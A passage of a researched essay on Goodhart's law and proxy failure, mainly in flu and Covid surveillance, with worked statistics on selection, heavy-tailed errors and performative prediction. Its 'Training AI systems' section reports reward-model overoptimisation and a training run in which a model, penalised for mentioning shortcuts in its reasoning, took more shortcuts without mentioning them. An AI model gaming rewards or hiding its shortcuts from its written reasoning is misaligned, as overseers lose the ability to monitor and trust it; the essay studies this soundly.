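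This is good evidence that the survey could rank states. Their evidence that it tracked changes over time is weaker. They found high correlations between the survey and the CDC's figures within each state, but the share of people with a first dose hardly ever falls, so any two measures of it will rise together. Bradley and colleagues found that the survey considerably exaggerated how fast the share rose. The defence also depends on the bias being steady, and Google Flu Trends failed because its bias changed.

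The CDC's count also had errors. KFF Health News reported in *Health Experts Worry CDC’s Covid Vaccination Rates Appear Inflated* that by December 2021 the agency had recorded 55.4 million people aged 65 and over with at least one dose, in a country with 54.1 million people of that age. When the CDC could not link a person's doses, it could count a second dose or booster as another first dose. That month it lowered the cap on its published coverage from 99.9% to 95%, partly for this reason. The result from May still holds, because this fault made the official count too high and the surveys' true error would therefore have been larger. KFF's polls had also matched the CDC's count closely until boosters arrived in the autumn.

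### What a better yardstick costs

A random sample removes most of the bias that comes from who chooses to take part, if most of the people chosen agree to answer. But the sample has to be large, because few people are ill in any week. If 2% of the population has flu-like symptoms, a random sample of 1,000 will include about 20 of them, and the 95% margin of error is about 0.9 percentage points. The true figure could be anywhere from 1.1% to 2.9%, which is too wide a range to judge a nowcast against. Reducing the margin to 0.2 points takes about 19,000 people every week, and doing the same for each of ten regions takes about 190,000.

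Careful design doesn't guarantee accuracy either. In India in 2021, a smaller, carefully designed survey estimated vaccination more accurately than the international version of the Facebook survey. But according to *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023), its weekly results were typically only as accurate as a random sample of nine people would be, compared with two for the Facebook survey.

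Laboratory tests can separate flu from other illnesses, but they cost money, and the rules on who gets tested have to stay the same. Blood tests for antibodies can detect past infections even in people who never felt ill or saw a doctor. Kubiak and McLean (2012), in *Why Was the 2009 Influenza Pandemic in England So Small?*, found that the official case numbers were consistent with a blood survey if there had been about 19 infections for every reported case. For the United States, Reed, Katz and colleagues (2012), in *Prevalence of Seropositivity to Pandemic Influenza A/H1N1 Virus in the United States*, tested 2,759 blood samples and estimated that 36.9% of people had antibodies to the new virus by the end of 2009. They then had to allow for vaccination and for antibodies people had before the pandemic. Such surveys can show how far off the weekly figures were, but too late to correct a nowcast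 during the outbreak.

Using several measures with different faults is often cheaper, because health agencies already collect many of them. A change in care-seeking affects doctor visits but should affect deaths much less, so deaths in England were useful evidence about the autumn wave. A Christmas shortage of routine patients raises the ILI rate but not the number of hospital admissions. But the measures will sometimes conflict, as they did in 2025–26. Forecasters therefore need to choose their main yardstick before the season starts, or they can pick whichever one makes their nowcast look best.

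## What does optimising a proxy do to it?

Optimising a measure means choosing or acting to get a high value of it. A forecaster who assesses a nowcast in several ways and reports the result that makes it look best is optimising a proxy on a small scale. The proxy is the nowcast's reported accuracy, and the target is its usefulness next winter. Most of the errors in flu and Covid-19 nowcasts described so far had outside causes, such as news coverage or a new variant. Optimisation adds other errors, some of which are regular enough to calculate.

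### Four kinds of failure

Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as a case in which optimisation makes the statistical relationship between a proxy and its target collapse. They call whoever uses the proxy the regulator, which in medicine could be a ministry, a hospital manager or a single doctor. Their four variants differ in what causes the collapse:

| Variant | What goes wrong | Health example |
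|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing high proxy values also selects for errors in the proxy | The hospital with this year's lowest death rate was probably lucky as well as good |
| Extremal | Extreme proxy values lie outside the range in which the proxy tracked the target | Lowering high blood pressure prevents strokes, but very low blood pressure is dangerous |
| Causal | The regulator acts on the proxy, or on something that ties it to the target, and breaks the link | Paracetamol brings down a fever without curing the infection |
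| Adversarial | Someone with different goals exploits the regulator's reliance on the proxy | A clinic paid per vaccination reports doses it never gave |

Regressional and extremal failures can occur through selection alone, in which the regulator accepts every option whose proxy value is above some threshold and rejects the rest. If a manager sends patients to the ten hospitals with the lowest death rates and changes nothing inside those hospitals, their average death rate will still probably be higher next year, because this year's low rate was partly luck.

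Manheim and Garrabrant describe two routes to extremal failure. A formula may be too simple for the new range, as it was for the modeller who had seen only between 60 and 120 flu searchers and had to guess what 200 would mean. Or the relationship between the proxy and what it measures may be different in that range. Hospital admissions, for example, track the severity of an epidemic until the beds are full, then stop rising however many people fall ill. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of rational agents, argues that extremal failure is harder to anticipate than regressional failure because behaviour changes sharply as optimisation increases.

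In causal failure, the regulator intervenes. Suppose a health ministry judges the size of an epidemic by recorded cases, which depend on ill people going to a doctor. If the ministry pays for everyone's taxi to the clinic, recorded cases rise even though no more people are ill. An intervention can also do good while making a proxy less reliable. Suppose exercise slows the resting pulse and strengthens the heart. If a programme gets everyone to exercise equally, the remaining differences in pulse will come mostly from other things, so pulse will be a poorer guide to whose heart is healthy, even though hearts in general are healthier.

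Adversarial failure requires a second party whose goals differ from the regulator's. The goals may have differed from the start, or the regulator's incentives may have created the difference. The usual example of incentives doing this is the story that British officials in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and people began to breed them, though Manheim and Garrabrant call this history "supposed". The second party can cause failure through any of the other mechanisms, so the variants overlap.

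*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the adversarial category is too broad to be very useful, and that regressional failure doesn't seem to be part of the original law. The second objection is fair. Goodhart was describing a relationship that broke down after central banks began relying on it, whereas regressional error is in the data before anyone selects anything. Manheim and Garrabrant still treat regressional failure as the most fundamental of the four categories, because it affects every inexact proxy.

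### How much of a high score is error?

Suppose a health department ranks 10,000 areas by a flu proxy to send help to the worst. Each area's proxy value is M = G + error, where G is its true flu level. In this example, G and the error are independent, and each follows the standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

An area with a proxy value of 4 may have a lot of flu, a large error or some of both. The two have the same distribution and enter the sum in the same way, so neither can be expected to contribute more than the other. On average each contributes 2. The expected flu level is therefore half the proxy:

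E[G | M] = M/2

The department sends help to the top 1%, which means areas with a proxy value above about 3.3. Their average is about 3.8 on the proxy but only 1.9 on flu. Selecting more strictly gives these results:

| Share of areas selected | Average proxy | Average flu level |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| 1% | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| 0.1% | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| One in a million | 7.0 | 3.5 |

The gap between proxy and target widens as selection becomes stricter, but the target keeps rising, and using the proxy is much better than choosing areas at random. If the department could have ranked areas by flu itself, its top 1% would have averaged 2.7, so using the proxy achieved about 70% of the possible gain.

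Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove the general formula. When both averages are zero, it becomes:

E[G | M] = M × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(error))

Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. If the variance of the errors is a quarter of the target's, the expected target is 1/1.25, or 80%, of the proxy.

*Embedded Agency* says regressional failure seems the easiest kind to beat, since Bayes' rule gives the right correction. In the flu example, the correction halves every proxy value. The department would then expect the correct amount of flu in the areas it chose, but would choose the same areas, because halving every value leaves the ranking unchanged. The correction improves the ranking only if some proxy values are noisier than others. Suppose a small town has a proxy value of 3 with an error variance of 3, and a city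 has a value of 2 with an error variance of 1/3. The formula gives 0.75 for the town and 1.5 for the city, which reverses their order.

Selection also weakens the correlation between proxy and target, from 0.71 across all 10,000 areas to about 0.30 within the top 1%. The areas in the top 1% all have high and fairly similar proxy values, and small differences between those values are a poor guide to differences in flu. An evaluator who looked only at the areas selected with the proxy might wrongly conclude that it had nearly stopped working.

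### When a few errors are very large

Now suppose that the proxy is exactly right in 9,900 of the 10,000 areas. In 50 areas a local news scare makes it ten units too high, and in another 50 a gap in the data makes it ten units too low. The variance of the errors is still 1 (one area in a hundred, times 10²), so the overall correlation is still 0.71. The results of selection are very different:

| Areas selected | Average proxy, normal errors | Average flu, normal errors | Average proxy, rare large errors | Average flu, rare large errors |
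|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 3.8 | 1.9 | 6.4 | 1.4 |
| 50 | 4.1 | 2.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 |

When the proxy's errors are rare but large, it is better for choosing 1,000 areas but useless for choosing 50. The 50 areas where the proxy is highest all have a news scare and, on average, an ordinary amount of flu.

In this example every large error is the same size, so a department that picked ten areas from those 50 would be ranking them by flu again. Real errors can vary in size without any obvious limit. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed if very large values are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. A common example is a power law, in which the chance of an error larger than x might be proportional to 1/x³, so that doubling x divides the chance by eight. Under a bell curve, doubling x from three standard deviations to six divides the chance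 by more than a million.

This difference explains why extreme proxy values can come to reflect error alone. Suppose two areas both have a proxy value of 6, but one has a high flu level of 2 and the other has an average level of 0. Their errors are then 4 and 6. If errors are normally distributed, an error of about 4 is some 22,000 times as likely as one of about 6, so a high flu level explains the proxy value far better than an unusually large error does. Under the power law, the smaller error is only five times as likely.

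If the proxy value rises to 60, the two areas need errors of 58 and 60. Under the power law these are almost equally likely, with a ratio of 1.15. At a proxy value of 600 the ratio is 1.01, and the proxy gives almost no information about flu. The average flu level among the selected areas falls back towards the average for all areas, which is what the department would have got by choosing areas at random.

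Heavy tails are a problem only if the error has a heavier tail than flu does. If flu itself sometimes reached 60 and errors hardly ever passed 5, a proxy value of 60 would be excellent evidence of a terrible outbreak.

### Useless or harmful

El-Mhamdi and Hoang worked out how the correlation between proxy and target changes among the options with the highest proxy values as selection becomes stricter. They did this for several combinations of target and error, assuming that the two are independent. They call Goodhart's law weak if the correlation goes to about zero, which makes further optimisation useless, and strong if it becomes negative, which makes further optimisation harmful.

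| Target | Error | Among the highest proxy values | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Correlation falls towards zero, extremely slowly | Very weak |
| Evenly spread between 0 and 1 | Exponential | Correlation reaches zero and the target levels off | Weak |
| Evenly spread between 0 and 1 | Power law | The target rises, then falls, and the correlation turns negative | Strong |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail than the target's | Correlation approaches 1 | None |
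| Power law | Power law with a thicker tail than the target's | Correlation turns negative | Strong |

The exponential distribution has a heavier tail than the bell curve and a lighter one than the power law. If errors follow it, the chance of an error exceeding x falls by the same factor with every equal step in x. Once the threshold is above 1, the highest value the target can have, the regulator who raises it further therefore removes good and bad options in the same proportion. If the average error is 0.1, the average target among the selected options stops at 0.90, however strict the selection becomes.

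A negative correlation can arise even though the proxy still contains the target, because when errors follow a power law, the larger an error must be to pass the threshold, the further it tends to overshoot. Suppose the threshold is 3 and the probability density of the errors falls as 1/x⁴. An option with a target value of 1 needs an error of at least 2, and those that pass have an average proxy value of 4.0. An option with a target value of 0 needs an error of at least 3, and those that pass have an average proxy value of 4.5. Among the options that pass, the worse ones score higher on average, so a regulator who keeps raising the threshold discards good options faster than bad ones. Eventually the average target value falls back to 0.5, the same as with no selection.

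El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough rule from these results for errors with thick tails. If the overall correlation is ρ, selecting a smaller fraction of the options than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.9, about what Google's original flu model achieved on past winters, the limit is just under half of all options. With 0.99, it is 14%. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

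For normally distributed errors they give a different rule, under which selection works well down to a fraction of about exp(−1/(2ε²)), where ε² is the variance of the error divided by that of the target. A correlation of 0.99 would then be good enough to select one option in 50 billion. If the errors had a different tail, the same correlation could fail at about one option in seven.

A proxy's correlation with its target is easy to calculate, but its largest errors are hard to estimate because they are rare. In weekly national flu data, an error that occurs in one week out of a thousand would appear about once in 19 years. Google's engineers chose the 45 queries out of 50 million that best matched past winters, but they had less than four years of data from which to judge how large the errors could get.

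El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommendation system whose user gradually gets used to whatever it recommends, an example of a prediction changing behaviour. The designers' measure was correct except that it greatly underestimated this effect. Over 100,000 possible settings of the system, the measure and the target had a correlation of 0.8. The setting with the best measured score, 61,099, had a true score of 986, while the best available true score was 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang warn that such a simple simulation is not compelling evidence about real systems. It does show that a measure can correlate well with the target over all the options even when the option a regulator would pick by that measure does very badly.

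### When errors depend on the target

Assuming that the error is independent of the target makes the mathematics easier, but in disease surveillance this assumption is often false. A bad flu season brings more news coverage, which prompts more healthy people to search, so the error tends to grow with the target. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop the independence assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*.

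They write ξ (the Greek letter xi) for the error, but its sign is inconsistent. Their description of the model has G = M + ξ, which would make a positive error mean that the proxy is too low. Their results use M = G + ξ, as El-Mhamdi and Hoang do, so a positive error means the proxy is too high. The formulas below use this second definition.

They also change the definitions to depend mainly on what happens to the target, since a falling correlation need not do any harm. As optimisation of the proxy increases without limit, there are four possible outcomes:

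| Outcome | Correlation among the highest proxy values | Average target |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | Stays positive | Goes to its maximum |
| Benign | Goes to zero | Goes to its maximum |
| Weak | Not part of the definition | Stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | Not part of the definition | Goes to its minimum |

The earlier example with normal errors is benign. The correlation had fallen to 0.30 in the top 1% and would fall further, but the average flu level went on rising. Majka and El-Mhamdi show that this remains true when target and error are correlated, as long as they are jointly normal and the target has the larger variance. If a is the variance of the target, b that of the error and c their covariance (a measure of how far they rise and fall together), the average target above a high threshold m is approximately:

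m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the average target is 67% of the threshold if the error is unrelated to the target (c = 0). If they rise together, with c = 0.3, it is 62%, because more of any high proxy value is error. If the error tends to be lower where the target is higher, with c = −0.3, it is 78%, because the error offsets part of a high target and an area needs even more flu to reach the threshold. These changes are modest, so dependence between the error and the target would probably do little damage on its own to a flu proxy with well-behaved errors.

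When errors are heavy-tailed and depend on the target, selecting for a high proxy can lead to a very low target. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which options with a low target tend to have large errors, as if the towns with the least flu had the biggest scares. The target has an average of 1 and a minimum of 0, and the errors follow a power law with density proportional to 1/x^b above a smallest error η. As the threshold m rises, the average target of the selected options approaches (η/m)^(b−1). If b = 3 and the threshold is ten times the smallest error, that average is about 0.01. A health department that chose the towns with the highest proxy values would be choosing those with almost no flu, which is the strong form of Goodhart's law under the new definitions.

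In this construction, a thinner tail makes the damage worse. With b = 5 instead of 3, the average target at the same threshold is about 0.0001. Large errors are rarer when the tail is thin, and here it takes an even lower target to produce one. The thickness of the tail is therefore not enough to predict how bad the damage will be. The result depends on the construction's particular link between target and error, so it doesn't show that thin tails are generally dangerous.

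The two papers define a "strong" Goodhart problem differently, so the same situation can get different labels. With an evenly spread target and independent power-law errors, the correlation turns negative, which El-Mhamdi and Hoang call strong. Under the 2025 definitions, the effect is weak, because the average target only falls back to 0.5, not to its minimum of 0.

### Training AI systems

Concern about AI training motivated much of this mathematics. Chatbot developers often train a reward model, a program that predicts which of two replies a person would prefer, and then optimise the chatbot to score well on it. In an early experiment, Gao and colleagues replaced human judges with a large reward model, so that they could measure the target cheaply. They trained smaller reward models to imitate it. As they optimised replies for a smaller model's score, the large model's score rose and later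 fell. Under the formula for normal errors it would have kept rising, so they concluded that the errors had some other distribution or that another of the four variants was involved. In October 2026, Google reported a newer case in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). A training run had accidentally penalised a model for shortcuts it discussed in its written reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google's full safety report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), adds that signs of shortcuts in the model's actual solutions became 26% more common. The run was small and not part of any released model. In a comparable run in which the penalty could not reach the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the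 penalty caused the drop, and so made the written reasoning a worse proxy for what the model was doing.

### Counting tests in the post

In April 2020 the British government set a target of 100,000 Covid-19 tests a day by the end of the month. The number of tests was a proxy for something harder to measure, such as how many infected people found out in time to avoid infecting others. The government's total included kits it had posted to people's homes, whether or not anyone had used them.

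As a made-up example, suppose laboratories complete 90,000 tests in a day and another 20,000 kits go out in the post. Counting the kits when they leave the warehouse gives a total of 110,000, which meets the target, while counting only results gives 90,000, which misses it. If a quarter of the posted kits never come back, 5,000 of the tests in the published total will never produce a result.

Sir David Norgrove, the chair of the UK Statistics Authority, complained about the figures in a letter to the health secretary, Matt Hancock, on 2 June. Research Professional News reported that one of his several objections was that they included posted tests. According to The Independent, Norgrove wrote that the government seemed to want the biggest total possible, "even at the expense of understanding". The government also did not explain in its daily briefings how many of the tests were repeats on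 the same person. Hancock (2020) replied on 11 June that the government had built the testing programme at great speed over two months to meet an urgent need, while trying to produce a range of statistics.

Both accounts may be partly right. A new programme might well count kits on dispatch simply because that number is available first, and Norgrove could only infer a motive from how ministers presented the totals. But a target gives officials a reason to keep the definition that gives the higher total, even after they know its faults. The target may also have sped up real testing, but the published total doesn't show whether it did, because it combined completed tests with kits in the post.

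In Manheim and Garrabrant's scheme, the type of failure depends on who relies on the proxy. In their example of a teacher who changes pupils' grades, the failure is causal if the teacher relies on the grades and adversarial if a school authority does. Similarly, if ministers used the test count to manage the epidemic, they made their own measure less useful. If the public used it to judge ministers, then ministers were deciding what counted in their own assessment.

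### Cost in place of need

Selecting people by a proxy can do harm even when nobody manipulates the proxy. In a 2019 paper in *Science*, Obermeyer and colleagues examined an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The algorithm predicted each patient's health care costs, and the health systems used the prediction as a stand-in for the patient's need for care. Cost is a natural choice because care for sick people generally costs more and insurers already record every payment.

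But the health system spent less on Black patients than on white patients who were equally ill, partly because Black patients had less access to care. Black patients were therefore sicker than white patients with the same predicted cost. The algorithm understated their needs, so fewer of them got extra care than their health justified.

Stricter selection makes such a gap matter more, even when the link between cost and need stays the same. Suppose, again with invented figures, that need has the same exponential distribution among Black and white patients, but that spending on a Black patient is 70% of spending on an equally ill white patient. If the cut-off for extra care is average spending on a white patient, a Black patient is 65% as likely as a white one to qualify. If places are scarcer and the cut-off is three times as high, a Black patient is 28% as likely to qualify.

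This fits the broad definition of regressional failure, since choosing patients by cost also selects for the difference between cost and need. In the flu example with normal errors, halving every proxy value gave a correct estimate on average. Here the error differs by race, so shrinking every score by the same proportion would leave Black patients just as far behind in the ranking. A more accurate prediction of cost would not have helped either, because the cost data already contained the inequality. The algorithm would have appeared to work well if tested against the next year's bills, and researchers found the fault only when they compared its scores with patients' health.

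## Was the failure of Google Flu Trends a case of Goodhart's law?

In most examples of Goodhart's law, somebody wants the proxy to be high. Loan applicants want a better credit score, and British ministers wanted to report 100,000 Covid-19 tests a day. Nobody seems to have wanted more Americans to search for flu. Google had no obvious reason to prefer a high estimate, and the searchers didn't know which queries counted. Yet the searches stopped tracking flu soon after people began to rely on them, just as the money supply had stopped tracking national income after central banks began to use it as a guide.

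### Two readings of the law

On a narrow reading, the law covers only regularities that fail because someone tried to use them to control an outcome. In Steele's example, wedding ring sales in April are a good guide to the number of weddings in June, and perhaps to births a year or so later. But a government that restricted ring sales to slow population growth would fail, because couples would marry without rings or have children without marrying. The equivalent for flu would be a health ministry that tried to reduce flu by blocking searches for symptoms.

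Nobody did anything like that, so on this reading Google Flu Trends suffered from ordinary distribution shift and overfitting. *Forecasting and nowcasting*, a section of the online textbook *Bit by Bit*, similarly attributes the failure to drift and "algorithmic confounding", in which a website's design shapes the behaviour that researchers are trying to measure there.

Read broadly, Goodhart's law covers any regularity that fails once people rely on it. *Goodhart's Law and Monetary Policy*, an article from CLU CERF, an economic research centre in California, defines the law in roughly this way. Google's estimates seem to fit this definition, since they went badly wrong within months of the launch.

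Goodhart's original sentence supports the narrow reading, because it requires "pressure" on the regularity "for control purposes". But his memoir *Whither Now?* (1997) gives a looser version, in which a government "seeks to rely on" a regularity for control purposes. A health department that used Google's estimates to decide where to send antiviral drugs might meet that condition, because it would be relying on the link between searches and flu to try to control flu. Even then, Goodhart's law would explain the failure only if that reliance broke the link.

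That is what happened in the British episode behind the law. The authorities had restricted bank lending almost continuously since 1939. In 1970, in research at the Bank of England, Goodhart found a fairly stable relationship between the money supply, incomes and interest rates. The Bank used this finding to argue for ending the restrictions, since it could then control the money supply through interest rates alone. The restrictions ended in 1971, and banks began to compete for deposits by offering higher interest. At times a company could borrow £1 million at, say, 10%, deposit it at 10.5% and keep £5,000 a year. Such deals increased the money supply even if nobody spent more. Within a couple of years, the relationship had broken down for broad money, which includes interest-bearing deposits, but it still held for narrow money. Critics blamed lax monetary policy, but Goodhart thinks the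 change of rules explains much of the breakdown.

This did not require anyone to fake figures. New rules changed what banks and borrowers did, much as a redesigned search engine changes what people type. But the Bank changed the rules partly because it trusted the regularity, while Google redesigned its search engine for reasons unrelated to estimating flu.

The link between searches and illness would mostly have broken even if Google had calculated its estimates and never shown them to anyone. The 2009 virus would still have spread in spring, and Google would still have added its new search features. Only news stories about the estimates depended on publication. The wide reading of Goodhart's law therefore fits the flu case only if "once people rely on it" means "after" and not "because". In that sense, the law would also cover a thermometer that breaks after someone buys it. Manheim and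 Garrabrant warn that people have stretched the law so far that the term's meaning may no longer be clear.

### Where there was optimisation

Google's engineers optimised the fit between searches and past flu. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, point out that training a deep learning model turns a measure into a target by definition, because training consists of improving a score. Choosing 45 queries out of 50 million by their correlation with the CDC's figures likewise made that correlation a target. In Manheim and Garrabrant's scheme this is regressional failure, since choosing the best matches also favours queries that matched by chance.

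Regressional failure helps explain why the model did worse on new data than on old. It doesn't explain why the second model's estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks, because queries that had matched flu by chance were as likely to make later estimates too low as too high.

Other queries matched flu because both followed the season. Manheim and Garrabrant call this mistake an ignored shared cause, meaning that a regulator assumes the proxy and the target are directly linked when a third factor drives both. Selecting queries by how well they match flu makes the problem worse, because a query can score as well by following the season as by following the illness.

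A different group of engineers was optimising the search engine for its users and for revenue. Their work changed the flu signal as a side effect, but it doesn't meet Manheim and Garrabrant's definition of a Goodhart effect, in which the optimiser uses the proxy to pursue the target. The search engineers weren't using flu queries as a proxy for anything. The nearest case in the paper is a planner who uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to put windmills, then builds so many that they slow the wind. The planner relied on the model when taking the action that made its predictions wrong, whereas the search engineers didn't use the flu model to design the search engine.

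The clearest Goodhart case would have been deliberate manipulation, which Lazer and colleagues call "red team" dynamics in *The Parable of Google Flu*, a 2014 article in *Science*. Their example is political campaigns and companies that knew journalists were watching Twitter and used various tactics to make their candidate or product trend. They add that manipulating such data becomes more tempting as researchers get better at monitoring it. However, they saw no sign of manipulation in Google Flu Trends. Outsiders couldn't see the counts for each query, so they might have missed a small attempt, but a manipulator would have had to guess which queries to inflate.

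### When people respond to a formula

The Lucas critique, named after the American economist Robert Lucas, explains why a change of policy can break a statistical relationship even if nobody cheats. Suppose unemployment is 5% when inflation matches expectations, and one percentage point lower for each point that inflation exceeds them. If people have long expected 2% inflation, unemployment will be 3% in years when inflation is 4%. A government might conclude from those years that permanent 4% inflation would keep unemployment at 3%. But once workers and employers expect 4%, unemployment returns to 5%.

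The old relationship was real and would have kept giving good forecasts under the old policy. It failed because people had based their decisions on that policy. Steele considers Lucas slightly less pessimistic than Goodhart because Lucas also suggested a remedy, building people's likely reactions into the model.

The critique fits Google's changes to its search engine better than Goodhart's wording does. It requires only that people's behaviour depends on rules that have since changed, whether or not anyone cares about the flu estimate. A model fitted to searches under the old design can't account for how users search under the new one.

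Hennessy and Goodhart apply Lucas's remedy to machine learning. In the simplest version of their model, each applicant inflates a characteristic by β/*c* (its slope in the formula divided by the cost of faking), which makes each prediction β²/*c* too high. The model assumes that future applicants follow the same true relationship as those in the honest historical data, that faking doesn't change anyone's real outcome, and that the statistician knows *c*.

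When several characteristics are equally hard to change, the error is the sum of their squared slopes divided by *c*. If *c* is 4, one characteristic with a slope of 2 gives an error of 1, while two characteristics with slopes of 1 give an error of 0.5. Ridge regression, a common method for preventing overfitting, limits the sum of the squared slopes, so it also limits this error.

The right correction depends on whether the cost of faking depends on the absolute amount or the percentage. If it depends on the absolute amount, the statistician can lower the intercept. But a large company can probably hide an extra £1 million in its accounts more easily than a small one. If the cost depends on the percentage, then with a slope of 2 and a *c* of 4, every company inflates its figure by 50%. A company with a true value of 10 reports 15, and the formula predicts 30 instead of 20. To correct this,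 the statistician has to reduce the slope to about 1.46. Companies then inflate by 37%, so the same company reports 13.7 and the prediction is 20 again.

Hennessy and Goodhart suggest a general procedure for finding such corrections. For each candidate formula, the statistician works out how people would fake under it, alters the honest data to match, and then chooses the formula with the smallest error on the altered data. The usual check, cross-validation, tests a formula on held-back parts of the same honest data. Hennessy and Goodhart report that it fails to detect the problem.

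A regularity therefore needn't collapse when people respond to its use, if the statistician can predict their response. People still fake because anyone who stopped would get a lower score than everyone else. In the simplest version, with a slope of 2, each applicant loses 0.5 by faking and gains nothing.

The correction also becomes unreliable when *c* varies between people. Suppose *c* is 4 for half the applicants and 1 for the rest. Predictions are too high by 1 for the first group and by 4 for the second, an average of 2.5. If the statistician lowers every prediction by 2.5, predictions will be 1.5 too low for the people who find faking hard and 1.5 too high for those who find it easy.

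The model predicts no faking in Google Flu Trends, because people who searched for flu gained nothing from a higher estimate. It would apply to the hypothetical cough medicine company that paid people to search, but it can't explain the system's actual errors.

### Predictions that change their own data

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge more interest, which makes default more likely. As *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) explains, their framework makes assumptions about how smoothly the data respond to the model, rather than about people's motives.

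In ordinary machine learning, the data come from a fixed distribution D. Here they come from D(θ), where θ stands for the settings of the model in use. The performative risk of a model is its average error on the data that it brings about:

PR(θ) = average loss of model θ on data from D(θ)

A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that results from deploying this one, so retraining on that data leaves it unchanged.

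A stable model may not have the lowest error. Adapting an example from the paper, suppose a borrower's chance of default is 60% plus a fifth of whatever chance the bank predicts. If the bank predicts 70%, the true rate is 74%. After retraining, it predicts 74%, and the rate becomes 74.8%. With further retraining, the predictions settle at 75%, where they match the true rate, so that model is stable. But a prediction of 83% has a slightly lower average squared error (0.183 against 0.188), because it raises the default rate to about 77%, and outcomes are easier to predict the further their probability is from 50%.

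In *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021), Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic stress that stable models can be far from optimal and develop methods for finding the optimum directly. In this example, though, the stable model seems better for everyone except the bank's statistician, because it predicts the true rate and causes fewer defaults.

Retraining doesn't always lead to a stable model. Suppose a traffic app predicts a jam whenever there was one the day before, and all the drivers avoid a road where it predicts a jam. The app will be wrong every day, however often its makers retrain it. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

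ε × β/γ < 1

Here ε is how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, β limits how abruptly the slope of the loss can change, and γ is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards around its minimum. (This β is not the slope in Hennessy and Goodhart's formula.) If the product is 0.5, each round of retraining at least halves the distance to the stable model. If it is 1 or more, retraining may never settle on a model. When the data respond only weakly to the model, the stable and optimal models are also close together.

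### From estimate to news to searches

A flu estimate could affect its own data if journalists reported it and their readers then searched for flu. This would change the proxy but not the illness. The estimate might also affect the official figure by prompting worried readers to see a doctor sooner, or reduce illness by persuading people to get vaccinated. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), an overview of the field, points out that some predictions are meant to change what happens, such as a warning that helps a patient avoid a disease.

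A small invented model shows what retraining would do to the loop through the news. Let one unit of searches be the number that one percentage point of flu normally produces:

searches = flu + *k* × estimate

estimate = *w* × searches

The number *k* is how strongly readers respond to the published estimate, and *w* is the weight the engineers give to searches. After each winter, they reset *w* to the value that would have been right for that winter's data. Suppose the true flu rate is always 6% and *w* starts at 0.4:

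| Winter | Estimate with a weak response (*k* = 0.5) | Estimate with a strong response (*k* = 1.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 4.6% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 8.3% |
| 3 | 5.1% | 4.1% |
| 4 | 6.5% | 9.6% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 3.5% |

With the weak response, the first winter's low estimate of 3% leads to few news searches, and the total is 7.5 units. The engineers see that 7.5 units went with 6% flu and raise *w* to 0.8. The next winter, higher estimates prompt more searches, and the estimate overshoots to 8%. The swings then shrink, and the estimate settles at 6%, even though a third of the searches now come from newspaper readers. With the strong response, each correction overshoots, and the swings from one winter to the next keep growing. In this example, the swings shrink if *k* is below 1 and grow if it is above 1.

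The table doesn't describe Google Flu Trends, since Google apparently left its American model unchanged from 2009 to 2013. Without retraining, the loop could only have magnified errors within a season, as Duclos suggested. The model behind the table also assumes that readers respond the same way every winter. Perdomo and colleagues make a similar assumption, that using the same model twice produces the same data. News coverage of flu is unlikely to be so regular, because it also depends on new viruses, official warnings and other news.

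There is evidence for parts of the loop. Newspapers reported Google's record estimates in the winter of 2012–13. Searches for one query had also jumped in 2008 when the *New York Times* mentioned it, although that article was about the launch of the service, not a high estimate. In early 2013, journalists were also covering a real epidemic and New York's emergency declaration, so readers might have searched just as much if Google had published nothing. To measure the loop, researchers would need to separate searches prompted by stories about Google's figures from those prompted by other flu stories, and nobody appears to have done so.

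### Why the label matters

On the available evidence, the failure of Google Flu Trends was mostly not a case of Goodhart's law in its original sense. If one accepts Manheim and Garrabrant's broader scheme, the way its engineers selected queries was a regressional failure. The news loop may have made the errors somewhat worse. Most of the rest of the failure was passive shift, in which the link between searches and illness changed for reasons unrelated to the estimates.

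Retraining can fix a passive shift. If a new search feature permanently raises flu searches by 30%, the engineers can cut the weight on searches from 1 to about 0.77, and the estimates will be right until something else changes. But if people are adapting to the estimates, the new weight may change their behaviour again, as in the right-hand column of the table. A company that pays for searches could respond to a lower weight by paying for more, or by switching to queries that still count.

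Treating a passive shift as an adaptive one can also make the shift harder to diagnose. Keeping the query list secret was a sensible defence against people who might react to it out of curiosity or for gain. But it prevented outsiders from finding out which queries had drifted, and drift was probably the larger problem.

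## How can divergence be detected while a system is running?

Google's flu estimates were too high for most of two years, although official figures to check them against came out every Friday. Anyone who runs a proxy can catch such an error within weeks by routinely comparing its estimates with the official figures. Detection is harder when official figures take months to arrive or don't exist, because the operator can examine only the proxy, which can look normal even when it is wrong.

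### Counting high and low weeks

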